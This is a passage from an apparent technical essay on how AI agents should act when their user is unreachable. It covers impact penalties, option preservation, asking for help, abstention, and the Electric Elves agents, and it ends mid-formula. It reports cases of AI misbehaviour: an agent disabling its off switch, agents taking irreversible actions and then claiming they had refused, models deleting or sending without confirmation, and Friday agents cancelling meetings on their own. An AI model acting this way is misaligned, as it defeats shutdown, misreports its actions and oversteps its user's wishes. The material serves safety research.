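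The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. An agent that uses this baseline will also resist changes that other people make. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats the sushi. A household learner with this baseline might lock the fridge to stop a flatmate from eating the leftovers.

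The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. An agent penalized for deviating from this baseline leaves the customer's dinner alone, but it can undo its own useful work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every moment it stays whole counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A household learner with the same baseline would bring the washing in from the rain and then hang it out again.

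The stepwise inaction baseline compares each act with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized only once for saving the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. The agent also has to simulate what follows each act, because some effects are delayed. For example, a vase placed on the belt is still whole one step later.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this baseline along with a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its real one. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

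$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Suppose the learner with the car has three auxiliary goals: driving the user to work, taking her to see her sister, and paying for a holiday. On a scale from 0 to 10, it could achieve 10, 8 and 4 if it does nothing, and 2, 3 and 9 if it sells the car. The changes add up to 18, and dividing by 22, the total for doing nothing, gives 0.82. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.55. If the learner counts each 10,000 dollars of gain as a reward of 1, a bid of 25,000 dollars, which is a gain of 5,000, is worth 0.5. This is less than the penalty, so the learner doesn't sell.

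After the crash, the penalty is too small to block the sale. The learner calculates a gain of 100,000 dollars, a reward of 10, while the penalty can't exceed 0.73 however much the three scores change. To block the sale, the designer would need a $\lambda$ of about 12, which would also block most useful work. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, where finishing the task earned 1, any $\lambda$ above 1 kept the agent from reaching its goal. A fixed penalty therefore gives little protection against an error that grows with the size of the shock.

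Turner and colleagues used those gridworlds to test whether an agent would wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, save a vase and then put it back, or block a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests. An agent with the full penalty passed all five, even though its auxiliary goals were random, and five random goals were enough to make an agent cautious. With a different baseline, the agent blocked the pallet or put the vase back. An agent penalised only for losing abilities disabled its off switch, because staying on increased what it could do.

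Krakovna and colleagues' results support the same baseline. Later work still uses it, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), which penalises only harmful changes.

Designers could instead let language models weigh side effects themselves, but they may do so unevenly. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a model could pay to avoid driving over animals, and every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

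A recent test addresses the choice of $\lambda$. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models, and adjusted $\lambda$ after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm just done, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful step and slightly less cautious after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati tested this update on a text game in which players face moral choices, in ten runs of 100 steps.

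| Rule | Rate of avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the action with fewest violations | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations than it did without a penalty, and earned about the same reward. But the rule works only if harm is observed, and a learner acting at night may not find out what harm it did until morning. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay weakens the guarantee only temporarily. A more serious limitation is that the rule controls a long-run average, and they say it suits extremely rare disasters less well. For example, a user sells her car perhaps once in ten years, so the learner would get no practice at it.

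The method also assumes that the baseline action does no harm. The game had no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations in each situation as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues had already explained why doing nothing can be a bad baseline. A car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing. A penalty measured against that crash wouldn't count coffee spilled on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. For the same reason, a learner that does nothing while a kitchen floods gets no penalty.

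A designer could pick a more sensible baseline, such as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues think this is hard to define for every task at once. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. That seems closer to what an absent user would want, because the agent is compared with how things would have gone if she had been there to decide. But while she is asleep, the learner has to guess how they would have gone.

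### Keep things as the user left them

The user's house contains evidence about what she would decide. If a fragile vase in a hallway is still whole, she has probably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) builds a method on this idea. The robot considers different things the person might care about, works out how likely each would have been to produce the scene, and adopts the most likely explanation. It then combines those inferred preferences with its instructions.

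Inferring what the user wants from the current state of the world can separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, whereas a general penalty on change discourages both. In one gridworld, a toy train needs a new battery to keep running, and a used battery can't be restored. Agents that penalised change treated using the battery as a side effect and let the train stop when their instructions didn't mention it. Shah and colleagues' robot saw that one battery had been used and the train was running, inferred that the person wanted it to run, and put in the other battery. In another test, it saw apples in a basket and picked more without being told to.

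This method did not interfere with a moving toy train in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, although Krakovna and colleagues expected it to interfere with other people because it takes the starting state as its guide. In one gridworld, a robot that penalised any deviation from the starting state broke the train at once to keep it in place. Shah and colleagues' robot let the train run, because the researchers had supplied the knowledge that trains move by themselves. They had also supplied a list of the features that might matter. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced much of this hand-built knowledge with learned models and taught simulated robots a movement skill from a single snapshot.

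An AI can't learn from a scene about risks the user never took. When the vase stood far from the person's usual path, Shah and colleagues' robot learned nothing about vases and broke it. A scene can also show a task the user hasn't finished. For example, she may have left her car at the kerb, planning to move it before the street cleaners come at eight.

Most importantly for a learner facing a market crash, how the user left things reflects what she believed at the time. If she went to bed with all her savings in cash, that shows she was content with cash at yesterday's prices.

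### Keep options open without knowing which ones matter

When Shah suggested preserving option value, Dai doubted that a narrow learner would know which options matter. He also asked why a learner that could handle uncertain long-term goals shouldn't just learn its user's ultimate goals. Shah replied that learning all of those exactly seems to run into philosophical difficulties, and that people don't yet know their own ultimate goals. But he said they do know some long-term instrumental goals, such as having the resources to influence the future. He thought a learner that was unsure about goals like these might naturally preserve options, though he expected this to depend on how the learner worked.

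Turner and colleagues' experiments with random auxiliary goals support Shah's position. The agents preserved useful options without any information about which ones mattered, presumably because very different goals depend on the same things. For example, whatever a user wants to do tomorrow will probably be easier if her house isn't flooded.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) provides a theorem that supports building an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, roughly her ability to influence what happens next. If she is reasonably good at pursuing her goals and the assistant looks far enough ahead, greater empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for her average reward across the goals she might have.

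Dai's objection arises because Shah's rule averages over goals. For nearly every goal that involves a car, another car of the same model is just as good. The user's attachment to the one that belonged to her father hardly affects the average, so an assistant that maximises options would swap it for a slightly newer car. The learner can also miscount options by using old prices. Similar cars sold for 12,000 dollars yesterday, and at that price the 120,000 dollars from selling hers would buy ten, so selling appears to give her far more choice than keeping it. Shah's rule works best for things that almost everyone needs, such as a dry house and a working phone. The learner should leave a particular possession alone unless it knows why she has it.

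Keeping one person's options open can also take options from others. For example, a learner that reserves the last two rental vans in town in case its user wants one leaves none for anyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies assistants that serve one user among several bystanders and measures how much influence the bystanders lose. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that an AI system should manage power fairly across people and over time, and offer people many options without overwhelming them.

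### Small steps and predicted approval

Small steps preserve options while giving up less, provided the user can undo them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts an agent's tools into four kinds. Pure tools only calculate, read tools look something up, write tools make changes that someone can correct later, and destructive tools make changes that nobody can undo. The classification depends on consequences, so sending an email is destructive even though it only adds a message to a mailbox, because someone has read it. Asking the bidder to wait until nine is irreversible by this standard too, but it is still a good step because it commits the user to nothing.

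Labels like these work best if the surrounding program enforces them. Before training, a small model in Kovalenko and Redchych's tests deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times on one set of tasks. Training helped a great deal with familiar tools, but what the model learned about asking first only partly transferred to new ones.

*GenericAgent* (2026) gives an example of limits that a system could enforce overnight. Its agent began choosing its own tasks once the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Its policy allowed inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible maintenance on the computer, but prohibited payments, publishing and destructive changes. This policy suits computer maintenance, but it would prevent a household learner from paying for services such as plumbing.

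Actions are often reversible only for a limited time. If the user can cancel the grocery order until ten but sleeps until eleven, she can't undo it. The effects of small steps also accumulate, and *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that one early irreversible action can limit every later correction. An agent may also repeat a step by accident. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a finding by Li that leading agents repeated an action in 56% to 74% of episodes in which the result of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. The learner should therefore confirm what happened before it tries again. The harness should write the report from its own records, because *AgentAbstain* (2026) found agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

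The last default is to do what a model of the user predicts she would approve. *AURA* (2025) gives the example of an agent that fills in online forms. If the user always approves a certain kind of low-risk sign-up, the agent may start completing them without asking. If she has never allowed that, it keeps asking.

How sure the agent needs to be depends on the stakes. If the act is worth $G$ to her when she approves and costs her $L$ when she doesn't, acting beats doing nothing when the probability of approval is above

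$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

When $G$ and $L$ are both 5 dollars, any chance of approval over 50% is enough. When $G$ is 5 and $L$ is 500, the agent needs 99%. If it starts with no idea how often she approves and estimates the chance after $n$ straight approvals as $(n+1)/(n+2)$, it would need about a hundred approvals in a row. Those approvals count only if they came under similar conditions, so even a thousand approved sales at stable prices would give the agent almost no evidence about what she would approve on the night of the crash.

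### A night with 10,000 dollars in cash

So far, the learner could protect the user's car by leaving it alone. Suppose instead that she goes to bed with 10,000 dollars in cash while the currency is unstable. By morning, the dollar will have either lost 20% of its purchasing power, with probability 0.6, or gained 10%, with probability 0.4. The learner has her permission to convert some of the cash, for a 1% fee, into something that keeps its value, but she isn't answering her phone. The table shows her gain or loss in last night's dollars.

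| | Dollar falls (60%) | Dollar rises (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | −2,000 | +1,000 | −800 |
| Convert half | −1,050 | +450 | −450 |
| Convert everything | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Doing nothing has both the lowest average result and the worst possible one. A learner with a stepwise inaction baseline would still give doing nothing a penalty of zero and penalise the conversion. Doing nothing is also harder to undo, because in the morning she can't sell at last night's rate. If the rate hasn't moved, converting everything and then converting it back costs her only 199 dollars. If the rate has moved, she can still convert the money back, but she has given up any gain she would have made by not converting.

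If the forecast chance of a fall were below about 37%, holding would do better on average than converting everything.

Now add one fact. Converted money stays locked until noon, and the user may need cash at eight. If she needs it and can't get it, she loses another 3,000 dollars. Let $q$ be the chance of that. Converting everything is now worth $-100 - 3{,}000q$ on average, so it beats holding only if

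$$q < \frac{800 - 100}{3{,}000} \approx 23\%$$

The worst case has also changed. Converting everything can now cost her up to 3,100 dollars, while holding can cost at most 2,000. An AI that only tries to avoid the worst outcome would switch from converting everything to converting nothing once it learned about the lock.

Whether converting half is a safe compromise depends on how much she needs at eight. If half the cash is enough, she loses 450 on average and 1,050 at worst, and converting half is the best choice on average whenever $q$ is above about 12%. If half isn't enough, she can lose 1,050 on the currency and fees and another 3,000 because she can't pay. That total of 4,050 is worse than the most she could lose by converting all of it or none of it.

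The learner mostly needs to know whether she has a payment due at eight, and for how much, rather than anything about her deeper values. Suppose $q$ is 30% and she would need all the cash. Without more information, the learner should hold, for an average loss of 800 dollars. If it can check her calendar, it converts everything when she has no payment due and holds when she does, which reduces the average loss to $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 800 = 310$ dollars. Reading the calendar therefore saves her 490 dollars on average, without changing anything in the world.

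### An order to try things in

A designer could have the learner go through these steps when it gets no answer.

1. Estimate at current prices what the user will lose if the learner does nothing until she can reply. If the loss is small, leave things alone and save the question. The bid for the car stops here, because she loses nothing she had by letting it expire.
2. Look up any fact that could change the choice, such as an exchange rate or an eight o'clock payment, using only tools that read.
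3. Try the user again, then her deputy, and say what has changed. Stop waiting while there is still time to act.
4. List the acts that her permission still covers. A prediction that she would approve doesn't add anything to the list.
5. Remove acts that she couldn't undo by the time she learns of them, unless doing nothing would cause a greater loss that she couldn't undo either. Calling a plumber to a flooding kitchen stays on the list for that reason.
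6. Compare what remains with doing nothing, on average and in the worst case, under each plausible account of what she wants. Choose the smallest step that prevents most of the loss. If the plausible accounts disagree about whether any step is better than doing nothing, do nothing.
7. Confirm that the step worked before repeating it. Tell her what happened, what it cost, and how long she has to undo it.
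8. Start again from the first step when a deadline passes or an important fact changes. Until then, continue routine arrangements whose reasons still hold.

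## Avoid irreversible mistakes, with a helper and without one

A learner can avoid actions the user couldn't undo only if it recognises them before trying them. Most learning methods can't do this, because they learn what an action does by trying it.

### Why learning by trial fails

Theories of learning by trial and error usually assume the learner can recover from any mistake. Researchers may return the learner to the start after each attempt, assume it can get from any situation to any other, or limit the loss from any one action. These assumptions suit a robot that practises stacking boxes in a laboratory, but not a learner that can sell the user's car, because it may be unable to get the car back.

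*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action brings high reward forever and the other low reward, and the learner can't tell which is which until it has tried one and can't go back. No method can guarantee a good result in this case unless the learner has some source of knowledge besides its own trials.

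*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a broader result about asymptotically optimal agents, which in any computable world eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position. This is a weak standard, since an agent meets it even when trapped where nothing it does can improve its reward. But to meet it, an agent must keep trying everything. If it gave up on some course of action, it would fail the standard in a world where one more try brings the highest reward forever, and nothing it has seen rules that world out.

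Suppose one of those courses of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent then has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues assume that the real world offers no way to collect nearly the highest reward forever, and conclude that such an agent will certainly end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning no longer able to reach its own destruction. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never be sure whether he was missing out on flying.

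### A harm the calculation leaves out

A learner that weighs probabilities can stop exploring before it has tried everything, once the likely gain no longer justifies the risk. But it can only weigh the risks in its model, and the same limit applies when it calculates the value of information.

Suppose the learner has cleaned the bath forty times with bleach and forty times with an acidic limescale remover, without any trouble, and now considers using them together. Its model predicts that the mixture will work either as well as one product or better. It would go ahead in either case, so it sees no value in asking. In fact the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A designer can't fix this by weighting harms more heavily, because the model gives the gas zero probability, so the expected harm stays zero.

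But the learner can notice that it has never used the two products together. It can then ask because the situation is unfamiliar, without knowing what might go wrong.

### Measuring regret against a helper

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turn this idea into a rule and prove how well it works. Their learner faces $T$ situations in turn. In each one, it either acts or asks a helper, who shows what she would do. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. Let $\mu_t(x, y)$ be the chance of avoiding one at step $t$ when the learner takes action $y$ in situation $x$, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of getting through all $T$ steps safely. Regret is how far the learner's probability falls short of the helper's:

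$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is what the helper would do in situation $x$.

Suppose the helper never causes a catastrophe, while a learner that never asks for help has a 99.9% chance of avoiding one on each decision. Over 1,000 decisions, the learner has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so its regret, the gap between its chance and the helper's, is 0.63. Learning theorists usually require only that the average regret per decision shrink towards zero, and by that measure a shortfall of 0.001 per decision looks excellent. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to shrink towards zero.

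The learner never observes $\mu$, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. The learner learns only from the helper's answers, so the proof depends on three assumptions about the helper and the world.

**The helper is competent.** She needn't be perfect, but low regret only means that the learner does about as well as she would. If the learner wakes the car's owner and she approves the sale because she hasn't heard about the crash, its regret is zero, but she still loses the equivalent of 8,000 dollars. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no available helper is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the job.

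**Her advice carries over to similar situations.** Formally, for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

where $\lVert x - x'\rVert$ is the distance between them and $L$ sets how quickly advice gets worse with distance. If $L$ is 0.1 and two situations are 0.05 apart, using the advice for one in the other adds at most half a percentage point to the risk. What counts as distance depends on how the situation is described. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good description would have to place those two spots far apart.

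**Her choices follow a learnable rule.** The rule must belong to a family that the learner knows, and the family must be simple enough that ordinary methods could learn the rule if mistakes were harmless.

Plaut and colleagues prove that without the third assumption, any learner whose questions become rarer is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the helper never would. Their proof uses a line divided into sections, where knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner find it in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the wrong action never carries a risk of catastrophe above 1 in 20,000. The learner makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions, so it knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it guesses, and is wrong half the time. Each wrong guess is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but with about 450,000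 of them, the learner's chance of avoiding one is below 1 in 70,000.

### The rule for asking

When all three assumptions hold, the learner can use a fairly simple procedure:

1. It keeps a list of rules that the helper might be following, with a weight for each.
2. On a small random share of decisions, it asks the helper anyway. It then lowers the weight of every rule that predicted her answer wrongly.
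3. On other decisions, it picks one of the rules at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes what that rule would do.
4. It searches its record of unfamiliar situations for ones where the helper chose that same action. If the nearest is further away than a set distance, it asks her, does what she says, and adds the new situation to the record.
5. Otherwise, it does what the chosen rule proposes.

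The fourth step doesn't require the learner to suspect any particular harm, or even to be unsure what the user wants. Like any check for out-of-range bids, it would make the learner ask about a bid of 120,000 dollars for the car, but a bid of 24,000 after a smaller crash might seem familiar enough that the learner wouldn't ask.

The proof multiplies two limits. The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one can be. The learner doesn't need to ask too many questions, because each answer makes the surrounding situations familiar.

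If $n$ numbers describe each situation, total regret shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of decisions that need a question shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The figures below are for $n = 1$ and leave out constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between the columns is meaningful.

| | Planned life of 1,000 decisions | Planned life of 1,000,000 decisions |
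|---|---|---|
| Distance that counts as unfamiliar | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total regret | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Share of decisions with a question | 32% | 10% |

The columns describe two learners with different planned lifetimes, not one learner as it gets older, since a learner can't take back a risk it has already run. The learner with the longer life has to apply a stricter test of familiarity from its first day. It asks more questions in total, about 100,000 instead of 320, but about a smaller share of its decisions.

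The improvement is much slower when situations are complicated. If each situation takes ten numbers to describe, the share of decisions the learner asks about falls only from 85% to 72%. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting the learner with a record of past decisions, so that it needn't ask about everything. They also note that the learner needs a perfect way to measure familiarity, which nobody has.

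That paper extends the method to a learner that has to earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. It measures regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and what the helper would have earned from the same starting point. If the helper would have reached Heaven and the learner ends up in Hell, the regret grows at every later step. The guarantee is weaker than before because only the average regret per step goes to zero. If rewards are at most 1 per step and a catastrophe can ruin all 10,000 steps, a 1% chance of catastrophe can reduce the total reward by 100 on average. That is only 0.01 per step, but the total possible loss grows with the length of the run.

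### Exploring only through a mentor

A learner could instead ask when it expects to learn a lot. Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Mentee that never experiments by itself. It hands control to a mentor for a while, watches what she does and what happens, and otherwise takes whatever action looks best by its current beliefs. It hands over control with probability

$$\beta = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

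where $V_{m,k}$ is how much the agent expected, $k$ steps ago, to learn from $m$ steps under the mentor, and $\eta$ sets how readily it asks. The fractions in front add up to 1. With $\eta$ at 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits from a single step adds $\tfrac12 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ to the probability. Mentee counts everything it might learn, so it may also ask about things that wouldn't change what it does.

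Mentee starts with a limited amount to learn, so the probability that it hands control to its mentor goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and it can do better. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and scored higher than both its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps.

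Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee explores safely. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly and destroy itself. The comparison with the mentor doesn't rule this out, because a mentor who took over after Mentee had fallen into a trap couldn't do any better. Mentee also needs to give the true world some probability from the start. It sees its reward after every step, whereas a learner acting overnight doesn't.

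### If the helper is away or changes her mind

The guarantees for a learner that asks for help assume that the helper always answers. Suppose one decision in ten is unfamiliar and the user can't reply a third of the time. In 1,000 decisions, the learner then faces about 33 unfamiliar ones with nobody to ask. If it goes ahead with its own choice each time, and each choice carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28%. The distance test still identifies the dangerous decisions, but the learner can only respond by falling back on a default action.

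Both papers by Plaut and colleagues also assume that the helper always does the same thing in the same situation. If a user has approved 30 payments to a charity and then loses faith in it, the next payment looks identical to the last. The distance between them is zero, so the learner pays. Its random questions will eventually reveal the change, but it gives old answers as much weight as new ones. After 30 approvals, it would take about 30 refusals for a rule of never paying to catch up with a rule of always paying.

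A designer could add the date to the description of each situation, so that old answers become more distant as time passes. If a year counts as a distance of 1 and the learner asks when the distance exceeds 0.1, it asks about the charity again roughly every five weeks. Like scheduled check-ins, these questions never stop, and the learner can't become self-sufficient if its user keeps changing her mind.

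### Plan for the worst of several guesses

A learner with nobody to ask can still use disagreement among its own predictions. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards for labelling pictures of handwritten digits, and all of them learned to do this well. The paper then tested the system on pictures of clothing and letters, for which it had never received any reward, and the networks' predictions differed.

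To choose a policy, the system drew 20 networks at random, found the one that predicted the lowest score for the current policy, and adjusted the policy to raise that network's prediction. It repeated this 100 times, drawing new networks each time. A policy trained this way avoids actions that even a few of the networks predict will turn out badly.

In one task, the system had to work out for itself what caution required. The labels ran from 0 to 9. A correct label $a$ earned $a + 1$ points and a wrong one lost $(a+2)/9$, so choosing 0 could win 1 or lose 2/9, while choosing 9 could win 10 or lose 11/9. If all ten digits are equally likely, blindly guessing any label loses 1/10 of a point on average, but higher labels risk bigger losses. The system could also ask for help, and each picture carried a signal that showed whether help was available. Asking earned 1/20 if it was and lost 11/9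 if it wasn't, the same loss as wrongly choosing 9.

When help was available, the policies planned against the worst guesses asked for it much more often on pictures of clothing than the ordinary policies did. When help wasn't available, they never asked for it and chose lower labels, which risked smaller losses. Nobody had told the system which actions were cautious.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues give percentages for a simpler task, in which the rewards were fixed at 1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for asking for help. A policy based on a single network asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing pictures. When the system planned for each picture separately, the most cautious policy asked about 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. It mostly handled letters such as "o" and "s" without help because they look like digits. It also asked about only 2% of the real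 digits, so its caution did little harm to its ordinary work. When the system had to find one policy for all the pictures at once, the most cautious policy asked about only 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters.

The researchers used a driving game to test the system on a harm it had not encountered in training. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, where hitting one was penalized. The researchers then put obstacles on the road. Ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, because driving fast on the road had always been rewarded. The cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks predicted that hitting an obstacle would be just as bad on the road.

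This partly solves the bleach problem. The learner doesn't need to have encountered the harm before, but at least some of its networks must generalize from other harms to the new one. If all of them predict that the mixture is safe, planning for the worst prediction changes nothing. Caution also required experience. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, the system hadn't yet learned that help was reliably useful, and planning for the worst no longer led it to ask more.

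The tasks are small, and the method requires a known model of how the world responds to each action, leaving only the rewards uncertain. Asking for help is treated as another action with a reward, and it returns no answer that the system could learn from. Perhaps most importantly for a learner whose user may be asleep, the system always received a signal showing whether help was available. Without that signal, asking would beat a blind guess on average only if help were more than 88% likely to be available.

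### When doing nothing is safe

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that has no helper but can always decline to act. Abstaining gives a reward of 0. Acting means following a policy the learner already has, and gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be. The learner sees the result only when it acts, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

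They assume that acting is worthwhile in the most familiar situation, and that the reward falls by at most $L$ per unit of distance from it. A learner that acts on its first turn whatever the situation can then have infinite expected regret. Suppose half of all situations are at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, the expected loss is infinite too.

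Their cautious rule works like this:

1. The learner draws a boundary at distance $\ln T$ around the most familiar situation, where $T$ is the number of decisions it expects to make. It always abstains outside the boundary.
2. It divides the area inside into small cells and keeps an average of the rewards it has received in each.
3. It acts in a cell unless the average is so low that, even after allowing for chance and for variation within the cell, acting there must be harmful. Then it abstains in that cell for good.

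Inside the boundary, the learner therefore acts until the evidence goes against it. It can take this risk because the boundary limits each loss. If $L$ is 1 and $T$ is a million, the boundary is at 13.8, so one act can lose about 14 times as much as the best act can gain, which is a large loss but recoverable over a million decisions.

Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret per decision goes to zero if situations come independently from the same distribution. Part of the regret comes from abstaining outside the boundary. If 1% of situations fall there, the learner gives up at most 0.01 per decision on average by abstaining. As with asking for help, progress becomes very slow when many numbers describe each situation. The learner also has to know $L$ in advance, and if the true value is higher than the one it uses, an act inside the boundary can lose more than the learner expects.

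The guarantee doesn't rule out lasting harm by the learner. Liaw and Plaut point out that in their model, a long enough run can make up for any single loss. That isn't true for a user who has lost her father's car, however many grocery orders the learner later gets right.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that no rule can guarantee this result when every situation is far from experience. Suppose a learner faces 1,000 decisions, all at distance 1,000, with $L$ at 1. In one world, acting always yields 1, and in another it always yields −999. The learner can't tell which world it is in without acting. If it never acts, it forgoes 1,000 in the first world. If it acts once to find out, it loses 999 in the second. When the two worlds are equally likely, its expected regret is about 500 either way. They conclude that the learner should abstain every time, since one trial could be disastrous.

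A learner that records prices in dollars is in a somewhat similar position on the night of the crash, because every price is suddenly far from anything it has seen. It would rightly refuse to sell the car, but if prices stayed ten times higher, it would still refuse to buy bread a year later. A learner that recorded relative prices would also turn down the bid, as it did the day before, but it would keep buying bread.

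### When doing nothing costs something

In Liaw and Plaut's model, the only price of abstaining is the gain the learner misses. With a burst pipe in the kitchen, abstaining does damage of its own. If that damage has a known size, the learner can take it into account. Let $v$ be the reward for acting in the most familiar situation and $c$ the cost of abstaining. At distance $d$, acting can't pay less than $v - Ld$, so it is certain to be better than abstaining when

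$$d < \frac{v + c}{L}$$

With $v = 1$ and $L = 0.5$, the learner can safely act up to distance 2 if abstaining has value 0, and up to distance 10 if abstaining has value −4. It should therefore be willing to take less familiar actions in an emergency, when abstaining is worse, than on an ordinary night.

The learner can't do this calculation if it doesn't know how bad the damage from waiting could get. The water might stop at the kitchen floor or bring down the ceiling below, and an unfamiliar repair might fix the leak or make it worse. Neither choice has a known limit on its losses, so the learner faces something close to "Heaven or Hell" again.

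The user can make this less likely by rehearsing emergencies with the learner while she is at home. If it shuts off the main water valve a few times while she watches, it will learn roughly what doing so can and can't damage, and the act will already be familiar in an emergency at four in the morning. She can do the same for a gas leak or a failed freezer. But she can rehearse only the emergencies she thinks of, and few people would think to rehearse for a night when the dollar loses nine-tenths of its value.

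## What happened when office assistants and self-driving cars got no answer

Designers can also learn from office assistants and self-driving cars, which have had to handle people not replying for years. Some of their time limits and default actions seemed sensible but failed in practice.

### Five minutes to reply

In the second half of 2000, ten researchers at the University of Southern California used Electric Elves, a system that gave each of them a software agent named Friday. Friday tracked its user's location, told her colleagues if she would be late, postponed meetings, offered her as a speaker and ordered her lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes what Friday did when its user didn't answer a question.

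The first version of Friday learned from the user's earlier choices which decisions to make alone and which to ask about. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room without any message. The researchers then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday made the decision itself.

This worked better at first, but it led to some dramatic failures once the system ran around the clock. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out without a reply. Tambe's Friday volunteered him as a speaker against his wishes, because it had overgeneralised from a few examples and then got no reply. It also cancelled his meeting with the division director, again because it had overgeneralised. Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a learned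 rule, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Friday's five-minute limit was far too short for most of these questions. Users took five minutes on average to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a talk. If the chance of a reply in the next minute stays constant, as the researchers assumed, the limit runs out before the user replies 37% of the time at a desk, 92% of the time on a handheld and 99.8% of the time for a talk.

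### Postponing the meeting to get an answer

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation. Let $P(t)$ be the probability density of a reply $t$ minutes after Friday asks, $Q_U$ the worth of the user's decision, $Q_F$ the worth of Friday's own, and $W(t)$ the cost of leaving the matter undecided until then. If Friday asks and takes the decision back after $T$ minutes, the expected utility is

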